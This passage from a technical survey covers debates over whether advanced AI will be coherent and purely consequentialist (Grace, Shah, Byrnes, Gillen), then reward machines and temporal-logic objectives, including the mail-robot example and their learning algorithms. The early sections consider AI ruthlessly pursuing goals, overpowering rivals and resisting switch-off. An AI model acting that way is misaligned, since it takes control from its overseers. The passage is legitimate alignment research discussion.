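These are hypotheses, and Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. She notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made people coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says there is arguably pressure towards goals, but only for systems that are already somewhat goal-directed. An agent without preferences is under no such pressure from within, and neither is one whose preferences are odd but consistent, such as valuing red balls more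 on Tuesdays. Grace agrees with Shah if he meant only that a coherent agent without apparent goals is logically possible. She disagrees with him because she thinks AI systems will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks.

### Coarser outcomes and simpler functions

Shah's U can treat any difference between two histories as important, so another reply is to restrict which differences count. Two histories belong to the same group if no optimisation process that is likely to exist would care which of them happened, and utility depends only on the group. For example, if a robot twitches in a random pattern R, probably no such process would care whether it follows R or another random pattern R′, so any group that contains a history with R also contains one with R′. No utility function on groups can then give the highest score to R alone.

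The mail robot's final square and note group histories in a similar way, so branches of the tree of histories meet again, as the toy theorem requires. So the reply does exclude something, although R can still tie with R′ for the highest score. But the right grouping depends on which people, companies and training methods exist and what they select for, and coherence doesn't supply those facts.

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post makes a further reply based on complexity, arguing that restating a rule-based policy as a goal about the history of the universe would probably take a description around 2 to the power 10⁸⁰ long, which no physical system could hold. Another commenter doubts this figure and adds that two reasonable measures of complexity can differ widely on which goals are simple.

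Shah's construction supports the doubt about the figure. A program for U needs only a program for the policy and a line that compares the policy's action with the actual one, so U is hardly more complex than the policy. For the twitching robot, the whole program would take a few lines. The complexity reply works better against policies without a pattern. A table that lists one of four moves, chosen at random, for every possible history of the mail robot takes up about 92 gigabytes for a 20-step episode and about 96 petabytes for a 30-step one.

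Shah grants that a utility function an agent explicitly stores and maximises has to be fairly simple, and he expects simple ones to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time. But using this weaker argument requires knowing how the agent works inside, not just that its behaviour is coherent.

### What "consequentialist" means

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that an act's rightness depends on its consequences. Researchers who debate the goals of future AI use the word differently, and don't always agree on its meaning. For Byrnes, a consequentialist preference is about the state of the world after a course of action is over, usually long after. A preference about what happens along the way is not consequentialist in this sense, and an agent with both kinds of preference is an impure consequentialist. He is interested in such agents because of his proposal for AI that lets people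 switch it off.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, strongly expects AI far more capable than people to have some preferences about future states, but thinks it could have other preferences too. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting pure consequentialism by default, and objects that nobody can derive this from coherence without assuming it first. He also considers the argument that competition might favour AIs that care only about results, and replies that a single AI could become powerful enough to prevent any rivals without being a pure consequentialist. Finally, he thinks preferences about results probably wouldn't displace the others as an AI reflects on its goals, because an agent need not treat a preference as a rule to get around. For example, somebody who sincerely wants to be a good friend may apply great ingenuity to being one.

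He is more worried about training, which selects for whatever earns the most reward. He thinks this danger is real for the kind of AI he expects, at least with the usual kinds of reward function, and hopes that other kinds would avoid it.

In the comments, Jeremy Gillen objected that Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky, who usually makes clear what the agent in each example values. In the restaurant example, it is obviously the pizza. Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky's utility functions apply to whole trajectories and suggested "farfuturepumping" as a name for what Byrnes had in mind. Byrnes wasn't persuaded but added a caveat to his essay. He had received a similar correction on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, where a commenter pointed out that earlier papers on shutdown had defined rewards or utilities on histories. One used triples of an action, an observation and another action, which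 were the complete histories in its three-step scenario.

Gillen also raised a problem that doesn't depend on the meaning of "consequentialist". An AI that prefers not to commit murder itself might build a successor without that preference, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive will want its successor to share that goal. Byrnes replied that a goal about the whole history can pass to successors just as reliably if it concerns the world and not the agent's own acts, such as a goal that people continuously keep their power. Gillen agreed, but would call that goal consequentialist too, since the AI chooses its actions by their expected consequences.

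Another participant, Ryan Greenblatt, argued that an AI that truly valued integrity would pass it on to a successor if its developers asked for an honest one. Gillen agreed that this followed from Greenblatt's assumptions, but said that nobody knows how to build such values so that they survive large increases in capability.

By the end, Gillen and Byrnes both expected advanced AI to be impure in Byrnes's sense. Byrnes has not written down a utility function on trajectories with the properties he wants, as he acknowledged when a commenter pressed him. Until somebody does, it remains possible that any such function is too complex for an AI to learn in practice.

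In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) describes a continuing disagreement between one camp that expects powerful AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly and another that points to people and language models, which plainly don't behave that way. Evidence about training can settle this disagreement, but coherence can't, because ruthless and considerate behaviour each maximise some utility function over histories. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes the mostly decent behaviour of language models to their imitation of human text, and he expects them to behave less decently as developers rely more on rewarding success at tasks by whatever means work.

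## Reward machines

Any behaviour fits some utility function over histories, so a designer with a particular goal needs a precise and compact way to write it down. Four notes about its past were enough for the mail robot. A reward machine encodes such notes as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and a rule for moving between them.

The idea comes from planning, where the planner already knows the transition probabilities. Bacchus and colleagues attached values to formulas in a temporal logic that describes the past, with operators such as "previously" and "since". *Representing Rewards with PLTL* explains that an ordinary logical formula denotes a set of states, whereas a formula with these operators denotes a set of finite sequences of states. For example, "the robot is in the office and was in the mail room earlier" is true of some histories that end in the office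 and false of others.

In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues applied automata of this kind to agents that have to learn how their environment works. They argue that since somebody has to program the reward function anyway, there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. A designer can draw the automaton directly or translate it from another language, such as temporal logic.

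### The parts of the machine

The designer chooses a vocabulary of events. For the mail robot, three are enough: *mail*, *office* and *server*. A labelling function L takes as input a step in the environment, from state s by action a to state s′, and returns the set of events that happened in that step. L returns {mail} when the robot's new square is the mail room, and the empty set when it is one of the 22 squares where nothing relevant happens. Because L's input includes the action, L could also return a fourth event when the robot pushes north against the glass wall of the mail room.

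The machine has a finite set of states U, one of which is the initial state u₀. It may also have terminal states, which end the episode. When the machine is in state u and the label is σ = L(s, a, s′), two rules apply:

- The transition rule gives the next machine state, u′ = δᵤ(u, σ).
- The reward rule gives the reward, r = δᵣ(u, σ).

A machine whose reward rule gives a number in this way is a simple reward machine. In the general version, δᵣ(u) is a whole reward function of s, a and s′, so the reward can also depend on details that the labels leave out, such as how hard a robot drives its joints. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) adopts this general definition. Their 2018 version attached reward functions to the transitions between machine states and had no terminal states. A machine whose only state is non-terminal can express any Markov reward.

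### The mail robot's machine

The mail robot's machine has four states. "Delivered" and "failed" are terminal, and the table gives the next state and the reward for the other two.

| Machine state | *mail* | *office* | *server* | No event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mail | Carrying mail, 0 | No mail, 0 | Failed, 0 | No mail, 0 |
| Carrying mail | Carrying mail, 0 | Delivered, 1 | Failed, 0 | Carrying mail, 0 |

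The robot now bases its decisions on the pair (s, u), where s is its square and u is the machine's state. The 25 × 4 = 100 pairs counted earlier are the states of a new MDP, the product of the grid and the machine. From (s, u), action a leads to (s′, u′) with the original probability p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. The next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, so the Markov property holds. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy for the product earns the same expected return in the original problem. Only 48 of the 100 pairs can occur. For instance, the robot can't be in the mail room while the machine is in "no mail".

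The shortest successful run takes 12 steps: four north to the mail room, four back and four east to the office.

| Step | Square entered | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Left edge, going north | Empty | No mail | 0 |
| 4 | Mail room | {mail} | Carrying mail | 0 |
| 5–11 | Left edge going south, then bottom edge | Empty | Carrying mail | 0 |
| 12 | Office | {office} | Delivered | 1 |

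With a discount factor γ of 0.9, and no discount on the first step's reward, the return is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. The robot passes through its starting corner again at step 8, with four steps left, and the value there is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The corner has two values because it belongs to two states of the product.

The machine removes the problems caused by rewarding positions. A robot that visits the office before the mail room earns nothing there. If somebody sets the robot down beyond the mail room, the machine stays in "no mail", so the robot can't collect a reward it hasn't earned. Entering the server room ends the episode, so no later reward can make up for it.

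### Replaying a step from every machine state

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on the product. A standard choice is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in state (s, u) and behaving optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′.

An agent that has the machine's rules can learn more from each step. Suppose the robot walks into the office without mail and earns nothing. It can calculate that the same step would have earned 1 if the machine had been in "carrying mail", and update its estimate for that state too. It thus learns how to finish the delivery before it has found the mail room.

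Toro Icarte and colleagues replay every step in this way from each machine state. In 2018 they kept a separate set of estimates for each state. In 2020 they switched to a single set that takes the machine state as an input, which is easier to combine with neural networks. The two methods are identical when the estimates are stored in a table.

Replay is valid because the machine's state does not affect how the robot moves, so each replayed step has the correct probability. Q-learning with a table therefore keeps its usual guarantee that the estimates lead to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

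The machine can also be used to add rewards that guide the agent's learning. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small planning problem and compute v(u), the best return the agent could get from each machine state u if it could choose the labels. For the mail robot, this is 0.9 from "no mail" and 1 from "carrying mail". They then set Φ(u) = −v(u), with Φ = 0 for terminal states, and add γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward at each step. The robot gets 0.09 for each step it spends without mail and 0.1 for each step it spends with it.

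It also gets 0.9 or 1 for entering the server room, but these extra rewards don't change which policy is best because their discounted sum is 0.9 over every possible history. In practice, they sped up Q-learning in grid worlds but didn't help in environments with continuous states.

### The first experiments

The 2018 experiments compared replay with ordinary Q-learning on the product and with hierarchical methods, which train a separate policy for each subgoal. In an office grid with four tasks, such as bringing coffee without stepping on decorations, the agent with replay learned to do all four optimally within 50,000 steps, which ordinary Q-learning didn't manage in the time allowed. The hierarchical agents learned quickly but settled on worse policies, because a policy trained only to get coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine even when using another would make the whole trip to the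 office shorter. Replay also performed best on ten crafting tasks in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, and on ten tasks that involved touching moving coloured balls in a given order.

In 2020 the group added a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as often as it could. It completed nine laps on average with replay and about six with a hierarchical method. The hierarchical agent ran at full speed to each point and overshot, while the agent with replay learned to brake before the turn. The same learning algorithm without either method was no better than random after 30 million steps.

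A second task required the robot to pass a chain of checkpoints, with a large reward only at the last one. The hierarchical method did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps. Replay was unreliable because no machine state gives the large reward until the robot has physically reached the last checkpoint.

Replay reduces the amount of experience an agent needs but usually requires more computation. On the ten crafting tasks, training took an average of 49 minutes with replay, compared with 1.3 minutes without it. The experiments also gave the agents a correct machine and error-free labels, which a designer can't count on outside a simulation.

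### Inferring the machine from traces

An agent that isn't given a reward machine can infer one from its traces, which record the labels it has seen and the rewards it has received. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), a longer version of a 2022 paper, extends an inference method by Xu and colleagues. The agent starts with a guess at the machine and learns with replay as if the guess were right. When a trace contradicts the guess, the agent saves the trace as a counterexample and looks for the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples so far.

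This search is a constraint problem. For a machine with n states, yes-or-no variables represent where each label leads from each state and which state the machine is in after each recorded sequence of labels. Other variables represent the rewards. A solver tries n = 1, then n = 2, and so on until it finds a solution.

Suppose the mail robot's episode continues after a delivery or a visit to the server room, though only one delivery can earn a reward. Leaving out empty labels, the robot records four traces:

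| Labels | Rewards |
|---|---|
| office | 0 |
| mail, office | 0, 1 |
| server, office | 0, 0 |
| server, mail, office | 0, 0, 0 |

A machine with one state can't fit the first two traces, because it would give the same reward for every visit to the office. A machine with two states fits the first three. To fit the third, the machine must still be in its initial state after the server room, since the office gives a reward in the other state. But then fetching the mail would earn the robot a reward at the office, which contradicts the fourth trace, so the agent needs a third state.

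Three states are enough for the whole task, one fewer than in the machine above. The inferred machine merges "delivered" and "failed" because neither leads to further reward. It tracks only the differences that affect rewards, so a designer couldn't use it to tell whether the robot had entered the server room.

This method fails when rewards are noisy. If two deliveries with identical labels earn 0.95 and 1.03, no ordinary reward machine fits both traces. If the labels differ slightly, a machine may fit, but only by using extra states to account for random variation. Corazza and colleagues therefore give each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. A trace fits if every reward lies within a known distance ε of the predicted mean. With ε = 0.1, a single transition with a mean of 0.99 fits both deliveries. The agent needs only the means, because machines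 with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policies.

They tested the method in a mining game and a farming game, with ten runs for each algorithm. Xu and colleagues' method ran out of time in both because it kept proposing larger machines. A simpler remedy, which repeats each surprising trace and averages the rewards, worked in the mining game but more slowly than the new method. In the farming game it got stuck because the agent could rarely repeat a trace. The new method learned the optimal policy in both games, and did as well as the others when there was no noise.

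The method is guaranteed to find a correct machine only if ε is known and the noise doesn't hide real differences. For example, it can't reliably distinguish rewards spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 from rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, although their means are 0.15 and 0.5.

Label errors are a separate problem, because a single missed event can leave the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. Toro Icarte and colleagues left this problem open in 2020, and *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses it.

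### Counting and retracing

A reward machine can distinguish histories only by regular patterns, the ones a finite automaton can recognise. These include sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions, but not unlimited counting. The mail robot's reward machine would need to count without limit if the two offices had to receive equal numbers of deliveries. As the first office's deliveries rise from 0 to 10, for example, a machine with ten states must be in the same state for at least two of the counts. It then gives the same rewards for the same later deliveries in both cases, so it gives the wrong reward in at least one of them.

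*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the machine. With two or more counters, it can in principle carry out any computation, but the policy may have to cover a huge number of counter values. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a stack, a list in which the machine can add or remove symbols only at the top. A stack is less powerful than two counters, but it is enough for the two offices if it holds one symbol for each delivery by which one office is ahead.

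In their main example, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way out and removes it when the agent reverses it on the way back. After 20 moves, the stack could hold any of more than a trillion sequences. But the agent needs only the top symbol to choose its next move back, so its policy can ignore the rest.

Varricchione and colleagues trained agents in 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes. The agent that saw only the top of the stack learned the task in all three. The agent that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest, as did an agent with counters, which stored the route as one very large number. Adding replay made the agent with counters fail there too. The task suits a stack unusually well, and a running-time limit also held back the agents with counters. In a simpler task about matching two counts,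 an agent with a counter and replay did about as well as the one that saw the top of the stack.

Seeing only the top of the stack is not always enough to choose the best action. The designer can check by solving the problem with the full stack and testing whether the symbols below the top ever affect the best action. This check requires a limit on the length of the stack and a problem small enough to solve.

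### Conditions on the long run

A discounted reward machine can also give the wrong result when a task never ends. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols four rooms and earns a reward for each completed round. A loose electrical wire blocks the shortest route. The robot can take a longer route or try to fix the wire, with a one-in-five chance of permanently disabling itself.

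Suppose a round takes 30 steps the long way and 20 with the wire fixed, the repair takes no time, and γ is 0.99. Patrolling the long way forever has a discounted value of about 2.87. The shorter route has a value of about 4.54, or 3.63 after allowing for the one in five chance of getting no reward. Discounting therefore favours the risk, and the robot attempts the repair, although the designer wanted a patrol that never stops.

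Hahn and colleagues mark some of the machine's transitions as accepting and require the agent to make accepting transitions infinitely often. The agent first maximises the probability of meeting this condition, then uses the discounted reward only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. The long way round meets the condition with probability 1 and the repair with probability 0.8, so the robot leaves the wire alone.

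With this kind of goal, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent chooses between a and b at every step, earns 1 for each a and nothing for b, and must choose b infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.99, choosing a forever earns 100 but breaks the condition. Choosing a for 1,000 steps and b from then on meets the condition and earns about 99.996. The agent can always earn slightly more by waiting longer before its first b, so no policy is optimal.

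Hahn and colleagues therefore look for policies that are nearly optimal. They convert the goal into an ordinary reward problem with a large bonus for meeting the long-run condition. They ran Q-learning on nine small problems whose products had between 6 and 1,254 states. Training took less than three minutes on each, and the learned values matched exact calculations. The bonus must be large enough to outweigh any gain in ordinary reward. The required size depends on how close the second-best policies come to meeting the condition, which a designer usually doesn't know in advance.

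### When the agent must remember more than the machine

A reward machine records what the reward depends on. If the agent sees only part of the environment, it may need to remember much more than that to act well. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) use reward machines to analyse this gap. Their agents have to learn what to remember without being given a machine.

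The study compares six neural networks, five with different kinds of memory and one with none, on three tasks. In the first, the agent must find and follow an invisible path, and any wrong step sends it back to the start. In the second, it must look at an object and later choose the matching side of a junction. In the third, it sees ten symbols and must reproduce them in reverse order. Each network was trained with and without a bonus for exploring, with ten runs per combination. The table gives average success rates for two of the networks when the task rewards only success, using one of the study's two bonuses.

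| Task | Network | No bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible path | LSTM | 14% | 17% |
| Invisible path | GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% |
| Object and junction | LSTM | 50% | 98% |
| Object and junction | GatedDeltaNet | 76% | 97% |
| Ten symbols | LSTM | 91% | 93% |
| Ten symbols | GatedDeltaNet | 33% | 31% |

For the invisible path, a machine needs only one non-terminal state to reproduce the reward, because the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The agent still has to remember the path, but the reward never directly trains it to do so. Exploring therefore mainly helps the networks that are good at retaining what they find. At the junction, the reward depends on one remembered fact, which most of the networks can store once they have learned to look for it. For the ten symbols, any machine that reproduces the reward must store the whole sequence, and exploring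 can't help because the agent sees the symbols whatever it does.

Malegaonkar and colleagues then changed the reward on the invisible path. A small reward for each step of real progress raised GatedDeltaNet from 17% to 67% without any exploration bonus. Equally frequent rewards for returning to familiar squares cut it to 2%. A small penalty for each wrong step reduced every network to zero, although it didn't change the optimal policy, because the agents learned to stay on squares they knew were safe. Adding either exploration bonus got the better networks moving again.

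The experiments cover three small tasks with one training algorithm, and the explanation of why the first two differ is inferred from the pattern of results, not proved. Still, the penalty result shows a limit of the product construction, which guarantees that a machine and its product have the same optimal policies but not that an agent will find one.

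## Goals written in temporal logic

A designer building a reward machine has to work out its states and choose a reward for every transition. With linear temporal logic (LTL), the designer can write down the requirement and have a program build the automaton. Amir Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977 for checking that computer systems behave as intended. Its formulas describe an infinite history from the present onward, unlike the logic that Bacchus and colleagues used for planning, which describes the history up to the present.

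### The operators

LTL uses the same kind of labels as a reward machine, but in an infinite sequence. The simplest formula is a single event, such as *office*, which is true whenever that event is among the labels. "Not", "and" and "or" have their usual meanings, and four operators refer to time.

| Formula | Reading | True at time i if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | Next φ | φ is true at time i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some time j ≥ i, and φ is true at every time from i to j − 1 |
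| F φ | Eventually φ | φ is true at some time j ≥ i |
| G φ | Always φ | φ is true at every time j ≥ i |

A history satisfies a formula that is true at its start. X and U would be enough, because F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ for "not F(not φ)". The mail robot's task is

F(mail and F office) and G(not server).

On the 12-step route described earlier, the robot enters the office at step 12, so "F office" is true at every step up to then. It enters the mail room at step 4, so "mail and F office" is true at that step, and the first half of the formula is true at the start. If the robot visits the office first and never goes back, "F office" is false when it reaches the mail room.

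The second half prohibits being in the server room forever, even after the delivery. The reward machine ended the episode at the delivery, so the formula that matches it is (not server) U (mail and ((not server) U office)).

Small changes in a formula can change the goal substantially. "F mail and F office" drops the required order. "G(if mail then F office)" is true even if the robot never fetches any mail. The goal that a patient take exactly one pill can be written as (not pill) U (pill and X G(not pill)). *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula of the same form for a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once.

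### Pass or fail

Under LTL, a policy's score is its satisfaction probability, the probability that the formula comes true. This is equivalent to using a utility function that assigns 1 to histories that satisfy the formula and 0 to the rest. Unlike a sum of rewards, this score can't reflect degrees of success. A delivery at step 12,000 counts as much as one at step 12, and ten deliveries count as much as one. A robot that enters the server room after years of faultless work gets the same 0 as one that goes there first.

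Suppose the short route runs past the server room's open door. The robot can deliver in 12 steps with a 5% risk of slipping into the room, or take a 40-step detour with no risk. The detour satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the short route with probability 0.95, so the detour is better by that measure. Under the mail robot's reward machine, with a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth 0.95 × 0.9¹¹, or about 0.30, and the detour is worth 0.9³⁹, or about 0.02.

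Judging a history only as pass or fail can also be too coarse. If somebody has locked the office, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, so a robot that waits outside with the mail ranks no higher than one that walks into the server room. Hahn and colleagues, whose machines combine rewards with long-run conditions, describe a robot that must bring both mail and coffee, preferably fetching the mail first so that the coffee stays hot. A formula can require that order but can't express a mild preference for it.

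### Classes of formula

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a classification that Zohar Manna and Pnueli published in 1987. The classification sorts goals by what a finite beginning of a history can show about whether they are met.

| Class | Example | What a finite history can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | not server and X(not server): stay out for the first two steps | Success or failure, by a fixed step |
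| Safety | G(not server): never enter the server room | Failure only |
| Guarantee | F office: reach the office at some point | Success only |
| Recurrence | G F office: keep coming back to the office forever | Neither |
| Persistence | F G charger: eventually stay at the charger for good | Neither |

Finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee formulas. They can be long, since "stay out for 100 steps" takes 100 terms. Recurrence and persistence are easy to confuse. A robot that shuttles between the office and the charger forever satisfies G F charger but not F G charger, because it always returns to the charger but never stays there. In Yang and colleagues' examples from standard control problems, keeping a pole balanced is a safety property, getting a car to its goal is a guarantee property, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is a persistence property.

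The mail robot's formula combines a guarantee property with a safety property, a combination that Manna and Pnueli called an obligation. If the robot enters the server room, a finite history is enough to establish that it has failed. No finite history can establish that it has succeeded, because it might still enter later. The version with "until" is a guarantee property, so whether the robot has satisfied it is known once the mail is delivered. These differences affect which goals an agent can learn reliably and which ones an observer can check while the agent runs.

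### From formula to policy

If the designer knows the MDP, a program can compute the best policy. It first translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite sequence if the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often while reading it. An ordinary finite automaton wouldn't work because it accepts a sequence only if it is in an accepting state when the sequence ends, and an infinite sequence never ends.

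For the mail robot, a Büchi automaton needs the same four states as the reward machine. "Delivered" is the only accepting state, and it is no longer terminal because a later visit to the server room moves the automaton to "failed". The automaton therefore visits "delivered" infinitely often exactly when the robot delivers the mail and never enters the server room.

Some formulas, including F G charger, cannot be recognized by any deterministic Büchi automaton. If one could recognize F G charger, it would have to reach an accepting state after finitely many steps when the robot stayed at the charger. If the robot then left briefly and came back, the automaton would have to reach an accepting state again, because the robot might stay this time. If the robot repeated this forever, the automaton would reach accepting states infinitely often and so accept a history in which the robot never stays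 at the charger for good.

One common remedy is a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of state sets, each with a good set and a bad set. It accepts if, for at least one pair, it visits good states infinitely often and bad states only finitely often. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton. The other common remedy is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which keeps the simpler condition but has two parts, with a free choice of when to jump from the first to the second. For F G charger, jumping means guessing that the robot will stay at the charger from then on. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lets the agent make this jump as an extra action.

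The program then forms the product of the automaton and the MDP, as with a reward machine, and looks for end components. An end component is a set of product states with permitted actions for each. These actions never lead out of the set, and they let the agent get from any state in it to any other. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, recall that an agent inside an end component can stay there forever and keep visiting every state in it, and that under any policy the agent eventually settles in some end component with probability 1.

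With a Büchi automaton, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. For the mail robot, the 24 squares outside the server room, each paired with "delivered", form an accepting end component as long as the permitted moves don't include any into the server room. Another end component, in which the robot wanders forever without fetching the mail, isn't accepting.

The last step is to maximise the probability of reaching an accepting end component. The program sets V = 1 inside these components, and elsewhere sets V(x) to the largest expected value of V(x′) over the available actions, where x′ is the next product state. It uses the smallest solution, so that runs that never reach an accepting end component add nothing to V. The computation takes polynomial time in the size of the product.

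These values don't always identify a good policy. The mail robot's moves always succeed, so V is 1 everywhere except in "failed". Every safe move keeps the value at 1 because the robot can still deliver later. A robot that picks any highest-valued move may therefore put off the delivery forever. Hahn and colleagues' software avoids this by choosing at random among the highest-valued moves.

The translation can produce a very large automaton. A formula of length n may need a nondeterministic automaton with about 2ⁿ states, which record what must still come true. Making it deterministic means tracking sets of those states, so their number can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. At n = 5 that is about 4 billion. Even a simple list such as "visit each of ten offices, in any order" takes 1,024 states, one for each set of offices visited so far. Many useful formulas need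 far fewer states, and in the 21 test problems that Hahn and colleagues used in 2018, no automaton had more than 25.

### Turning a formula into rewards

A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, and often doesn't know which transitions are possible, so it can't compute end components in advance. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual approach, which is to attach rewards to the product's transitions and run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. The hard part is choosing rewards so that the policy that earns the most reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

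Sadigh, Kim and colleagues made an early attempt to turn a temporal logic formula into rewards in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014). For each pair in a Rabin automaton, they trained a separate policy, with a positive reward in the pair's good states and a negative reward in its bad ones. They claimed to prove that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then at least one pair yields such a policy, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. Hahn and colleagues refuted this theorem in 2018 with two small counterexamples.

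The first has four cells in a square. In terms of the mail robot, the robot starts in one corner, with a charger in each neighbouring cell and the server room in the opposite corner. It can rest or go, and going moves it horizontally or vertically with equal probability. It must eventually stay at one of the chargers for good and never enter the server room. Going once and then resting always works.

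However, one Rabin pair gives a reward only for the first charger, and the other only for the second. Under the first reward, a robot that lands at the second charger does better by leaving, even though leaving takes it back to the start half the time and into the server room the other half. Its probability x of ending up at the first charger satisfies x = ½ + ½ · ½ · x, so x = ⅔. The same happens under the second reward with the chargers swapped, so the best policy under either reward fails a third of the time.

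In the second counterexample, frequent rewards make up for a risk of failure. The patrol robot that gambles on repairing a loose wire is a later version of this example. Hahn and colleagues also compare a policy that is sure to visit an accepting state every ten steps with one that has an even chance of visiting one at every step and otherwise never does. The first satisfies the goal with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. If each visit earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the sure policy is worth about 10.5 and the gamble 50. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help, because the gamble's value approaches five times that of the sure policy.

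A correct scheme must reward the agent for visiting accepting states infinitely many times, regardless of how frequent the visits are. Hahn and colleagues end the run with a small probability 1 − ζ at each accepting transition and give a reward only when the run ends this way. A history with infinitely many accepting transitions therefore earns the reward with probability 1, while one with k accepting transitions earns it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. For k = 40, this is about 33% if ζ is 0.99 and 0.4% if ζ is 0.9999. A program with full access to each MDP confirmed that Q-learning with this scheme found the right satisfaction probabilities on all 21 test problems.

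Bozkurt and colleagues warn that Q-learning without discounting can settle on the wrong values. If every estimate starts at 1, for example, nothing ever lowers it. They therefore use two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and multiplies later rewards by γ_B. Every other state gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ, which is much closer to 1.

Suppose the agent visits an accepting state every tenth step. Its return G, counted from one of these visits, satisfies G = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γ⁹ G, so G = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ⁹). The table compares this history with one that starts well and then fails.

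| History | Return with γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.9999 | Return with γ_B = 0.999, γ = 0.999999 | Score under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting state every tenth step, forever | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Accepting state at each of the first 40 steps, then never | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0 |

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy's value tends to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, if γ_B also approaches 1 but much more slowly.

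With any fixed discount factor, the agent still has a reason to hurry, but this is harmless in a deterministic environment. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that discounting a goal of safe arrival in such an environment makes the fastest successful policy optimal, and every success still ranks above every failure.

When outcomes depend on chance, hurrying can lower the agent's probability of success. In the earlier example of the 12-step route with a 5% risk, suppose a delivery gives a reward of 1. The safe detour has the higher discounted reward only if γ raised to the number of extra steps exceeds 0.95. That allows 5 extra steps if γ is 0.99 and 512 if γ is 0.9999. For any fixed γ below 1, the risky route has the higher discounted reward if the detour is long enough. Alur and colleagues use the same idea to prove that no discounted reward, even one that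 depends on the whole history, has the right optimal policies for "eventually reach the goal" under all transition probabilities.

The corrected schemes therefore have a threshold for each problem, a value below 1 that is high enough to make the best policy for the rewards exactly optimal for the formula. No single value works for every problem. Alur and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so in practice people choose a large default. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) considers methods with such guarantees impractical because it is unclear how to choose these settings and the methods need so much experience.

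Another option is to replace the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. Le and colleagues prove that every LTL formula has an exact translation of this kind, without a threshold, if a reward machine supplies the rewards. A Markov reward isn't enough, because a single visit to a state has no effect on the long-run average. A car that visits the petrol station once and then stays away therefore has the same average as one that never visits. Le and colleagues' learning algorithm, however, solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1, so learning still depends on that limit.

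### Histories that end

LTLf is a version of LTL for finite histories. It has the same operators, but "always" means "at every step up to the last", "eventually" means "by the last step", and X φ is false at the last step because nothing follows it. Unlike a finitary formula, an LTLf formula doesn't fix in advance how long the history may be.

Recurrence and persistence lose their usual meaning in LTLf. At the last step, F office and G office both mean that the robot is in the office. G F office and F G office are therefore both true exactly when the robot finishes there, and LTLf can't express an endless patrol.

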